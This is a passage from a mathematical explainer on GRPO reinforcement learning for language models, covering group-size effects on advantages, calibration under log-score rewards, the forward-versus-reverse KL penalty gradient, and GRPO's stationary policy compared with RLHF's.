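Since μ_old and σ_old are the same for every answer to a prompt, answers with higher average rewards have higher expected advantages, and differences between rewards keep their relative sizes. The table compares the two extremes for an old policy that gives three answers equal probability.

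| Rewards of the three answers | Expected advantages, G = 2 | Expected advantages, very large G |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | −0.67, 0, 0.67 | −0.82, −0.59, 1.41 |
| 0, 9, 10 | −0.67, 0, 0.67 | −1.41, 0.59, 0.82 |

With groups of two, GRPO treats both sets of rewards alike because the answers rank in the same order. With large groups, it discourages the middle answer when that answer earns 1 and encourages it when it earns 9.

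Neither extreme depends on the units of the reward. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the mean by the same amount, and multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies r − m and s equally, so the advantages don't change. In RLHF, by contrast, doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Because GRPO normalizes each group separately, a prompt whose answers score between 0.50 and 0.51 can produce updates as large as one whose answers score between 0 and 10, unless the stabilizer c is large enough to matter.

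Because of the normalization, the weight of a comparison between two answers depends on the other answers in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two answers, their advantages are 1 and −1, a gap of 2. If it contains all four, the gap is about 0.9, and the second answer's advantage is positive. The paper uses this example to prove that GRPO is not equivalent to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and computes each pair's margin independently of other answers.

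The insensitivity to scale also rules out a fixed objective like the average of F(p) when a prompt has three or more different rewards. If a policy starts by always giving the worst of three answers and gradually moves its probability to the middle one, every group along the way contains only those two answers, so the advantages are the same as for right-or-wrong rewards. The reward term's slope along this path adds up to F(1) − F(0), which is 1 for groups of two, whatever the rewards are. Moving from the middle answer to the best one adds another 1, for a total of 2, but moving directly from the worst to the best adds only 1. If the expected updates were the gradient of a fixed function, both routes would give the same total. The same argument works for every group size, since F(1) − F(0) is always positive. With graded rewards we therefore have to rely on the other meaning of an implicit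 objective, the stationary policy.

### An example where group size reverses the preference

Suppose answer A earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, while answer B always earns 1. A has the higher average reward, 4 against 1, but B wins 60% of their comparisons. Groups of two therefore favor B, and very large groups favor A. If the old policy gives each answer half its probability, the preference changes between groups of four and groups of five:

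| Group size | Expected advantage of A | Expected advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| very large | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Even in very large groups, noise weakens the preference for A. If A earned exactly 4 every time, its advantage would be 1 instead of 0.40, because the standard deviation would be 1.5 instead of 3.8.

The result also depends on the old policy. Suppose it almost always answers B, so that a group rarely contains more than one A. When a single A appears among G − 1 Bs, each with a reward of 1, normalization gives it an advantage of √(G−1) if it earns 10 and −√(G−1) if it earns 0. As in a group of two, the advantage doesn't reflect how large the winning reward is. A's expected advantage is −0.2√(G−1), or about −0.77 with 16 answers per group, so GRPO makes A even rarer although its average reward is four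 times B's. Increasing G makes the expected advantage more negative until groups are large enough to contain several As.

If the old policy almost always answers A, B's expected advantage in groups of five is about −0.30. At that group size, GRPO favors whichever answer is already dominant. The large-group formula is therefore inaccurate for answers the model rarely gives, much as the arcsine transform is for prompts the model rarely solves.

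### Subtracting the mean without dividing

Without the division by s, the advantage is just r_i − m. An answer's own reward makes up 1/G of the group mean, and the other answers contribute μ_old on average. The expected advantage is therefore

$$r(o)-\frac{r(o)+(G-1)\mu_{\text{old}}}{G}=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\big(r(o)-\mu_{\text{old}}\big).$$

Apart from the constant factor, this is the answer's average reward minus the old policy's average reward. The reward term then favors the same answers as RLHF's expected reward, whatever the group size and whether rewards are noisy or fixed. In the example, with groups of two and an old policy that gives A and B equally often, A now gets 0.75 and B gets −0.75. The drawbacks are that β again has to suit the reward's units and that prompts with widely spread rewards have more influence on training.

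This result holds only if an answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers in its group. Some trainers break this condition by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that subtracting the mean then changes the objective, with or without the division. In a group of two, both answers receive the same diversity bonus, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Two good answers each get an advantage of zero, whether they are different or identical.

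The paper tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, with a reward meant to make a 9-billion-parameter model reproduce the distribution of human answers. GRPO with two samples per question and no division raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model collapsed onto the majority answer. With the division added back, the error was 0.51. A corrected version, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error from 0.20 to 0.08.

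### Predicting chance outcomes

The difference between counting wins and measuring rewards matters when a model states probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Predicting 70% earns −0.61 on average, while predicting 99% earns −1.39 because it loses heavily when the event doesn't happen. But if both predictions are in the same group of two, the 99% prediction wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so groups of two favor it.

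Large groups don't solve this problem, because a single observed outcome scores every prediction in the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that GRPO then divides by one standard deviation when the event happens and by another when it doesn't. For an event with true chance t, the expected advantage of a prediction u is approximately

$$t\,\frac{r(u,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1+c}+(1-t)\,\frac{r(u,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0+c},$$

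where 1 means that the event happened, 0 means that it didn't, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each case. If the model's predictions cluster above 50%, small differences between them matter more when the event fails to happen. This makes σ₀ larger than σ₁, and the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

When the predictions cluster tightly around u and c is negligible, σ₁ is proportional to 1/u and σ₀ to 1/(1−u). The update then pulls the predictions toward a target whose odds are

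$$\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

For t = 0.7, a model that correctly predicts 70% gets a target of 84%. Once it predicts 84%, the target rises to 93%, and it keeps rising toward 100% as the model follows it. If each prediction in a large group had its own independent outcome, GRPO would divide by a single standard deviation, and the honest prediction would have the highest expected advantage.

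Bereket and Leskovec tested four algorithms on two tasks. The first used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of positive answers. The model for this task was a table of learned preferences over the predictions 0.01 to 0.99. For the second task, they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The outcomes came from real CRISPR experiments, and the test set used genes absent from the training data. Each group contained four predictions.

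The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better), which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting the predictions into ten bins.

| Algorithm | Synthetic questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the synthetic task, GRPO learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 50% and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy was almost the same for all four algorithms, about 75% on the first task and 67% to 68% on the second, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%.

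The algorithms in the first two rows differ only in the division, so comparing them shows its effect. The expected log score is highest for predictions that match the true probabilities, so an algorithm that maximizes expected reward should become well calibrated, as the other three did. A different objective therefore explains GRPO's failure better than poor optimization does. Clipping doesn't explain it either, because the synthetic results hardly changed with one or ten updates per batch or with a much tighter clipping range. The gene experiment may exaggerate the practical damage. GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late point as the other algorithms to see where it would end up.

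A later experiment found the same effect in a much larger model. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. It measured forecasts by the Brier score, the squared error of the stated probabilities, so lower is better. With a log-score reward, training with the division worsened the score from 0.731 to 0.779, while training without it improved the score to 0.687. The division made no statistically significant difference to how often the model's top choice was correct.

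In these runs the division again made the forecasts too confident, but it doesn't always do so when an event has more than two possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, the division changes each outcome's target from its true probability to a value proportional to that probability divided by the outcome's σ + c. Depending on the standard deviations, this can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another.

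## What does the KL penalty in GRPO penalize?

GRPO uses the penalty D_i to limit how far the model moves from the reference policy. The average of D_i over the model's own answers is the reverse KL, as DeepSeek intended, but the gradient that GRPO computes from D_i is that of the forward KL. The optimizer follows this gradient, so the penalty strongly discourages the model from losing answers that the reference policy gives, but only weakly discourages it from adding answers that the reference policy avoids.

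### The value and the gradient

For a single answer, write δ for π_ref(o|q)/π(o|q), so that D = δ − log δ − 1. If answers come from π, and π gives some probability to every answer that π_ref can produce, then δ averages to 1. This cancels the −1 and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}[D]=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(o|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)}\right]=\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Training software doesn't differentiate this average. It takes answers that the model has already produced and differentiates D for each one, which gives (1 − δ)∇log π. At the start of a round, when π = π_old, the average of these gradients is

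$$\sum_o \pi\,(1-\delta)\,\nabla\log\pi=\sum_o\nabla\pi-\sum_o\pi_{\text{ref}}\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi).$$

The sum of ∇π is again zero, and the other sum is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which depends on π only through −Σ π_ref log π. Vojnovic and Yun derive this result. Tang and Munos (2025) also derive it in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, but they call this divergence the "reverse" KL.

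We can check this with the earlier two-answer example, where π_ref gives each answer probability 0.5. Suppose π gives the first answer probability x = 0.9 and the second 0.1. D is 0.143 for the first answer and 2.391 for the second. Their average under π is 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 2.391 = 0.368, which is the reverse KL.

As x increases, D changes at a rate of 0.494 for the first answer and 40 for the second. The average rate is 0.9 × 0.494 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.444. This equals the slope of the forward KL, −0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1. The slope of the reverse KL is only log 9 = 2.197.

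The difference arises because π appears twice in the average of D, once inside D and once in the probabilities of the answers. Increasing x makes the second answer, which has the larger D, less frequent. This lowers the average at a rate of 2.391 − 0.143 = 2.247 (before rounding), so the net rate is 4.444 − 2.247 = 2.197. GRPO leaves out this effect because it treats the sampled answers as fixed.

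Combined with Davis and Recht's result, the calculation gives a fixed objective for GRPO with its penalty. With right-or-wrong rewards, one update per batch and a penalty on whole answers, the expected update is the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[F(p(q))-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)\big].$$

### Lost answers and new answers

The gradient of each divergence multiplies ∇log π by a coefficient. The penalty lowers an answer's probability when the coefficient is positive and raises it when the coefficient is negative. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two coefficients, which are 1 − δ for GRPO and −log δ for the reverse KL.

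| Policy's probability relative to the reference's | GRPO's coefficient | Reverse KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 10 times | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| equal | 0 | 0 |
| one tenth | −9 | −2.30 |
| one hundredth | −99 | −4.61 |

GRPO's coefficient never exceeds 1 when the policy gives an answer more often than the reference does, but it has no lower limit when the policy gives an answer less often. With β = 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty pushes an overrepresented answer down with a weight of at most 0.04, which is small next to typical advantages of around 1. If the policy gives an answer at one hundredth of the reference rate, the penalty pushes it up with a weight of almost 4, larger than any advantage in a group of four. Under the reverse KL, a hundredfold difference in either direction would produce a weight of about 0.18.

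With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, GRPO's upward push reaches 1 only when the policy gives an answer about a thousand times less often than the reference. At that ratio, the push from the reverse KL would be 0.007.

The two divergences also differ in how much they grow when the policy adopts a new answer. Suppose the policy raises one answer to a probability of 50% and shrinks all others in proportion. The reverse KL is 2.8 if the reference gave that answer one time in a thousand, and 6.2 if it gave it one time in a million. The forward KL is about 0.69 in both cases, because it depends almost entirely on how much the other answers shrank. The penalty for adopting a very unusual answer is therefore much smaller with forward KL, provided that the policy keeps the usual answers too.

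GRPO can correct for a neglected answer only when that answer is sampled. Suppose the reference gives an answer half the time and the policy gives it one time in a thousand. Only 1.6% of groups of 16 samples contain it. In those groups the answer's coefficient is −499, and in the rest the penalty has almost no effect. Liu and colleagues warn that such rare, large coefficients can destabilize training. If the policy drops an answer completely, the forward KL is infinite, but the answer is never sampled, so the penalty can't restore it.

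### Restoring the reverse KL

Vojnovic and Yun describe a simple repair, which is to multiply the penalty by the probability ratio ρ = π/π_old. At the start of a round, ρ equals 1, so the value of the penalty doesn't change. But ρ has a gradient of its own, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla(\rho D)=\nabla D+D\,\nabla\log\pi\qquad\text{when }\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}.$$

The extra term accounts for the change in how often each answer appears. In the two-answer example, it contributes the missing −2.247.

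The repair also works later in the round, when π has moved away from π_old. Weighting answers from π_old by ρ gives the same average as sampling from π, so the average of ρD is the reverse KL for every π. For a single answer, the terms in δ cancel and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla(\rho D)=\rho\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi .$$

The coefficient of −99 in the table thus becomes −4.61, multiplied by ρ.

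Other methods can produce the reverse KL gradient. Researchers usually describe them using three labels from a blog post by John Schulman: k1 is log(π/π_ref), k2 is half the square of k1, and k3 is GRPO's D. A trainer can add an estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does, or subtract it from the reward as a fixed number, as is usual with PPO. The table shows the average result for answers sampled from π.

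| Estimate | Average value | Gradient if added to the loss | Gradient if subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reverse KL | zero | reverse KL |
| k2 | approximately the reverse KL | reverse KL | neither KL |
| k3 | reverse KL | forward KL | reverse KL minus forward KL |

An accurate estimate of the KL can therefore have a useless gradient, as k1 does when used in the loss. k2 is less accurate but has the right gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, so the reported penalty is accurate, but the model trains exactly as it would with k2.

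Subtracting k3 from the reward can push the policy away from the reference. In the two-answer example, the slope at x = 0.9 is 2.197 − 4.444 = −2.247, so the penalty raises x, moving it further from the reference value of 0.5.

Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the right gradient in REINFORCE or RLOO, but in GRPO, subtracting it before normalization can magnify small differences in the penalty. For example, if a group consists of two correct answers with penalties of 0.01 and 0.02, their adjusted rewards are 0.99 and 0.98, which normalization turns into advantages of 1 and −1. This difference in penalty then has as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, however small β is. Keeping the penalty as a separate term, with the factor ρ, avoids this.

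Researchers disagree about whether GRPO's forward KL is a mistake. Tang and Munos call it a bug. They note that k3 is k1 plus the term δ − 1, which averages to zero and only reduces noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the average value of k3 unchanged but multiplies its average gradient by λ. The penalty's average gradient therefore comes entirely from a term that isn't needed to estimate the KL, and a negative λ would reverse its direction. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead treat the forward and reverse KL as alternative designs, and work out the weighting each needs when the samples come from an older policy.

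### Penalties on individual tokens

GRPO implementations apply D to each token instead of each answer. In this version, δ compares the probabilities that π_ref and π give to the next token after the same preceding text, or prefix. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the average gradient is then

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{o_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\nabla\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|q,o_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|q,o_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

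where o_{<t} is the prefix before token t. The forward KL between whole answers is also a sum of forward KLs for single tokens, but it averages over prefixes written by π_ref. GRPO averages over prefixes written by π.

For example, suppose the first token of an answer determines whether it uses algebra or geometry. The reference chooses each half the time, but the policy chooses geometry only 1% of the time. Within geometry, the reference divides its answers equally between two methods, while the policy divides them 90% to 10%, which gives a forward KL of 0.51. The forward KL between whole answers weights this term by the reference's 0.5 probability of choosing geometry, so it adds 0.26, whereas GRPO's penalty weights it by the policy's 0.01, so it adds only 0.005. GRPO still penalizes the policy for rarely choosing geometry, but barely penalizes it for favoring one geometry method over the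 other.

The example also shows that the token-level penalty doesn't have a fixed objective. Its pull on the choice between the two geometry methods depends on how often the policy chooses geometry, but its pull on the choice of geometry doesn't depend on how the policy splits its choices between the two methods. The gradient of a fixed function would have both dependences or neither. The objective F(p) − β KL(π_ref‖π) is therefore exact only for a penalty on whole answers.

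Multiplying each token's penalty by that token's probability ratio restores the reverse direction, but not the full gradient. The reverse KL between whole answers does average over prefixes written by π, so the token-level values add up correctly. However, as Tang and Munos point out, the token-level gradient omits each token's effect on the text that follows. Suppose a certain first token leads to 100 further tokens, on each of which the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference's by 0.1. The full gradient adds 10 to the coefficient of that first token, but the token-level gradient adds nothing. The remedy is to give each token the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer:

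$$\sum_t\left(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(o_s|q,o_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_s|q,o_{<s})}\right)\nabla\log\pi(o_t|q,o_{<t}).$$

This formula assumes that the answers come from the current policy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that if they come from an older policy, an exact correction needs the product of the ratios of all tokens up to the current token. Such products are very noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Trainers therefore generally use single-token ratios, which introduces some bias.

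Applying k3 to whole answers would cause a similar problem, because δ is the exponential of a log-probability difference that can build up over the whole text. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies its penalty to the whole sequence because the models it studies can't use the usual token-by-token probabilities. It replaces k3 with k2 to avoid this problem, and k2 does better in its comparison on Sudoku puzzles.

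### Effects in experiments

The choice between the forward and reverse KL matters little while the policy stays close to the reference. In the two-answer example, the slopes are almost equal at x = 0.6 (0.42 for the forward KL and 0.41 for the reverse), but at x = 0.99 they are 49.5 and 4.6. Tang and Munos found the same pattern when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, using either k3 in the loss or the correct token-level gradient. Both versions reached about the same reward at the same distance from the reference.

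In a second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the reverse KL between them, so the two policies started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, and gradients that included effects on later tokens reduced it faster, while k3 made little progress. This test had no reward, so it doesn't show how much the penalties affect reasoning ability.

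Liu and colleagues tested GRPO itself on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, using one update per batch. They set β to 0.5, more than ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Adding k1 to the loss gave almost the same training curves as using no penalty, as the theory predicts. The policy stayed closer to the reference with k2 than with k3, and rewards and answer lengths varied less.

The largest measured differences in accuracy come from Shah and colleagues, who trained two models on 7,500 problems from MATH. They used RLOO instead of GRPO, so the normalization problem didn't arise. With Qwen2.5-7B and β = 0.05, subtracting k1 from the reward instead of adding k3 to the loss gave an average relative improvement of 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the improvements were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on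 the sciences.

The KL's direction may not be the only cause of these gains. Subtracting k1 from the reward also accounts for later tokens, unlike using k3 in the loss. The same β may also restrain the model more strongly in one version than in the other. Performance fell as β rose, so a weaker restraint alone could have improved it.

Shah and colleagues also tested a version closer to the repair. They added k3 to the loss and subtracted it from the reward, which supplies the missing part of the gradient. With β = 0.1, this did better than k3 in the loss alone, and it gave the best results of any version on the science tests. Subtracting k3 from the reward without adding it to the loss made training collapse, partly or completely, at every β from 0.05 to 1. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to bias and noise. The wrong-way push in the two-answer example suggests one way the bias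 could cause it.

It remains unclear why the correct gradient leads to better models. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, as expected, and that k1 in the reward produced a policy with lower entropy, which spread its probability less widely. They say that neither finding explains the difference in accuracy. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with their correct version, k2, so the correction's effect on entropy differed between the two experiments.

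### Keeping, correcting or dropping the penalty

DeepSeek has since adopted the repair. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later model, multiplies k3 by the ratio between the current and old policies. It describes the resulting gradient as unbiased and says that it differs most from the original for tokens that the current policy produces much less often than the reference does. GRPO's coefficient is largest for those tokens. The ratio corrects the gradient for each token, but the gradient still omits effects on later text.

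Other developers have dropped the penalty, as in *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum*. Shah and colleagues point to the DAPO recipe, whose developers argue that removing the KL penalty allows more exploration and saves memory. They also say that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL loss term. Without the penalty, a trainer doesn't need to store the reference model or run it on every sampled answer.

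Verifiable rewards weaken one of the original reasons for the KL penalty. In RLHF, the penalty helps stop a model from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, which is less of a danger when a program checks the final answer. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, training without a penalty worked better than every version with one.

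The penalty can still stabilize training when the samples are out of date. Large training runs often generate answers on some machines while others update the model, so the answers come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues simulated this with a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. They set β to 0.005 and tested delay settings of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

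According to Liu and colleagues, the ProRL recipe for long runs keeps a penalty based on k2 and periodically replaces the reference with a more recent model. The penalty then limits how quickly the model changes without tying it permanently to its starting point. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths (β).

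## Which policy does GRPO settle on, and how does it differ from RLHF's?

GRPO's reward term raises the probability of answers that score better than the policy's other answers, and its penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference. The policy stops changing when these two effects balance for every answer. Vojnovic and Yun derived the condition for this balance and compared the resulting policy with the one that maximizes the RLHF objective.

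### The RLHF solution

For one prompt, RLHF maximizes expected reward minus β times the reverse KL. Both terms are averages over answers from π, so they combine into one:

$$\sum_o\pi(o|q)\,r(o|q)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi),\qquad \hat\pi(o|q)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)\,e^{r(o|q)/\beta},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of π̂ add up to 1. Since Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, the unique maximum is at π = π̂. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this form. The result is older than RLHF. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen and Todorov found the same exponential form in control theory in 2005 and 2007, and researchers on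 language models largely rediscovered it.

RLHF thus multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the odds of the better answer over the worse one rise by a factor of e (about 2.7) when β = 1, and by a factor of e²⁵ (about 72 billion) when β = 0.04.

### Logarithmic pooling

Vojnovic and Yun describe this solution as logarithmic pooling, a statistical method for merging several people's probability estimates into one. It raises each estimate to a power that serves as its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product to sum to 1. Here, one estimate is the reference policy, with weight 1. The other, with weight 1/β, gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, a rule from Luce's 1959 theory of choice.

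Suppose the reference gives the better of two answers a probability of 0.2. For rewards of 1 and 0, Luce's rule gives that answer 0.73. With β = 1, multiplying the reference's and Luce's probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.73 for the better answer and 0.8 × 0.27 for the other, which rescale to 0.40 and 0.60. Averaging the two probabilities would give the better answer 0.47. The two methods differ most when one of the probabilities is zero, because the product is then zero but the average can still be positive. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) models a network of agents who combine their neighbors' beliefs by multiplication, whereas standard models of how opinions spread use averaging.

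In the strict form of logarithmic pooling, the weights add up to 1, so for a question with two answers the pooled probability always lies between the two estimates. RLHF's weights add up to 1 + 1/β, so its policy can be more confident than either estimate. For example, if the two estimates for the better answer are 0.2 and 0.73, the policy at β = 0.04 gives that answer almost all the probability.

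Pooling by multiplication makes it easy to combine information. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a theorem that strict logarithmic pooling is the only rule with external Bayesianity, which means that if everyone learns the same new evidence, the result is the same whether they update their estimates before or after pooling. RLHF has a related property that GRPO lacks. Training fully on one reward, and then on a second with the first result as the reference, leads to the same policy as training once on the sum of the two rewards.

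### The stationary condition

In the idealized version of GRPO without clipping, a round maximizes

$$\sum_o\pi(o|q)\,\mathcal P_G(o|\pi_{\text{old}})-\beta\sum_o\pi_{\text{old}}(o|q)\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)}{\pi(o|q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)}{\pi(o|q)}-1\right],$$

where 𝒫_G is the expected advantage of an answer against G − 1 others from the old policy. At a maximum, a small increase in any answer's probability must raise this sum at the same rate λ. If two rates differed, moving a little probability from one answer to the other would improve the result. Differentiating gives

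$$\mathcal P_G(o|\pi_{\text{old}})+\beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(o|q)\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)}{\pi(o|q)^2}-\frac{1}{\pi(o|q)}\right]=\lambda .$$

A stationary policy satisfies this equation when the samples come from the same policy. Setting π_old = π leaves

$$\mathcal P_G(o|\pi)+\beta\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)}{\pi(o|q)}-1\right]=\lambda .$$

To find λ, multiply by π(o|q) and add up over all answers. The bracket contributes nothing, because π_ref and π both sum to 1, so λ equals the policy's average expected advantage. Solving for π then gives Vojnovic and Yun's condition:

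$$\pi(o|q)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)}{1-x(o)},\qquad x(o)=\frac{\mathcal P_G(o|\pi)-\mathbb E_{o'\sim\pi}[\mathcal P_G(o'|\pi)]}{\beta}.$$

The advantages in every group add up to zero, so the average in the numerator is always zero and x is an answer's expected advantage divided by β. The derivation assumes that π gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference can produce, which is true of a neural network because it never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

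GRPO multiplies an answer's reference probability by 1/(1 − x). An answer with average performance keeps its reference probability, one with x = 0.5 becomes twice as likely, and one with x = 0.9 becomes ten times as likely. At x = −9, an answer keeps a tenth of its reference probability, whereas a factor of e^x would leave it about a ten-thousandth. The factor 1/(1 − x) comes from the forward-KL gradient of GRPO's penalty, which strongly discourages the policy from dropping answers the reference model gives.

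Both policies give positive probabilities, so 1 − x must be positive. This means no answer in a stationary policy can have an expected advantage as large as β. With β = 0.04 this limit is tight, since advantages in a mixed group are typically around 1. The policy can meet it only by producing its best answers so often that they score barely above the group average.

In GRPO's condition, π also appears on both sides. RLHF's factor e^(r/β) depends only on the reward, so one can compute the solution directly from π_ref and r. GRPO's factor depends on the expected advantage, which depends on how good the policy's other answers are and so on π itself. The equation has to be solved for π, and only simple cases have an explicit formula.

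### Questions with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a and b, and p is the probability of a. Vojnovic and Yun define the margin γ as the probability that a gets a higher reward than b in a direct comparison, minus the probability that it gets a lower one. If rewards are fixed and a has the higher one, γ = 1.

In a group of two, a gains an advantage only when the other answer is b, so its expected advantage is (1 − p)γ. Substituting this into the condition gives a quadratic equation, whose solution for γ > 0 is

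$$p=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}+\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^2+\frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,p_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

When β = γ this simplifies to √p_ref. In a very large group with fixed rewards, a's expected advantage is √((1−p)/p), and the solution is

$$p=\frac{1+2\beta^2p_{\text{ref}}+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2p_{\text{ref}}(1-p_{\text{ref}})}}{2(1+\beta^2)} .$$

Each formula has a lower bound that holds for any positive p_ref, because an expected advantage must stay below β. For groups of two, (1 − p)γ < β, so p > 1 − β/γ. For very large groups, √((1−p)/p) < β, so p > 1/(1 + β²).

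The same formulas give the total success probability when many answers are correct and rewards are right-or-wrong, because all correct answers have the same expected advantage. For other group sizes, a correct answer's expected advantage is (1 − p)F′(p), where F is the transform of the success probability that GRPO's reward term climbs. The resting point then satisfies

$$p(1-p)\,F'(p)=\beta\,(p-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

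which one can solve numerically. The table uses it for groups of 16. It shows the probability of the better answer when the reference gives it 0.2 and the rewards are 1 and 0.

| β | RLHF | GRPO, G = 2 | GRPO, G = 16 | GRPO, very large G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.974 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| 0.04 | 1 − 6×10⁻¹¹ | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

GRPO moves further from the reference policy than RLHF does when the penalty β is large, but RLHF moves much further when β is small. As β falls, the probability of the worse answer under GRPO shrinks in proportion to β for groups of two and to β² for very large groups, while under RLHF it shrinks exponentially. With β = 0.04 and groups of two, GRPO would still give the worse answer about 3% of the time.

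GRPO favors the better answer more when groups are larger because it divides by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun point out that in very large groups, this division has the same effect as replacing β with βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. As the policy becomes more consistent, σ falls and the penalty weakens. At p = 0.999, σ is about 0.03, so a β of 0.04 acts like one of about 0.001.

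The table uses rewards of 1 and 0. If they were 10 and 0, RLHF's probability at β = 1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.9998, while GRPO's would stay the same. The two methods can therefore give very different policies at the same β, and a comparison between them means little unless it states the reward scale.

### Graded and noisy rewards

An example with three answers shows how much of the reward each method uses. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and let β = 1. Solving the conditions gives the following probabilities, listed from the worst answer to the best.

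| Rewards | RLHF | GRPO, G = 2 | GRPO, very large G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.24, 0.58 | 0.11, 0.13, 0.76 |
| 0, 9, 10 | 0.00, 0.27, 0.73 | 0.18, 0.24, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.35, 0.58 |

With groups of two, only the ranking of the rewards matters, so both rows are the same. With large groups, GRPO gives the middle answer more probability when its reward is close to the best one.

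When rewards are noisy, GRPO can favor one answer with groups of two and the opposite answer with very large groups. In the earlier example, answer A earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while answer B always earns 1. B wins 60% of comparisons, so its margin is 0.2. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.04, GRPO with groups of two settles on a policy that answers B 91% of the time. With very large groups, it settles on A about 97% of the time, and RLHF's policy almost always answers A too.

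### Answers the reference almost never gives

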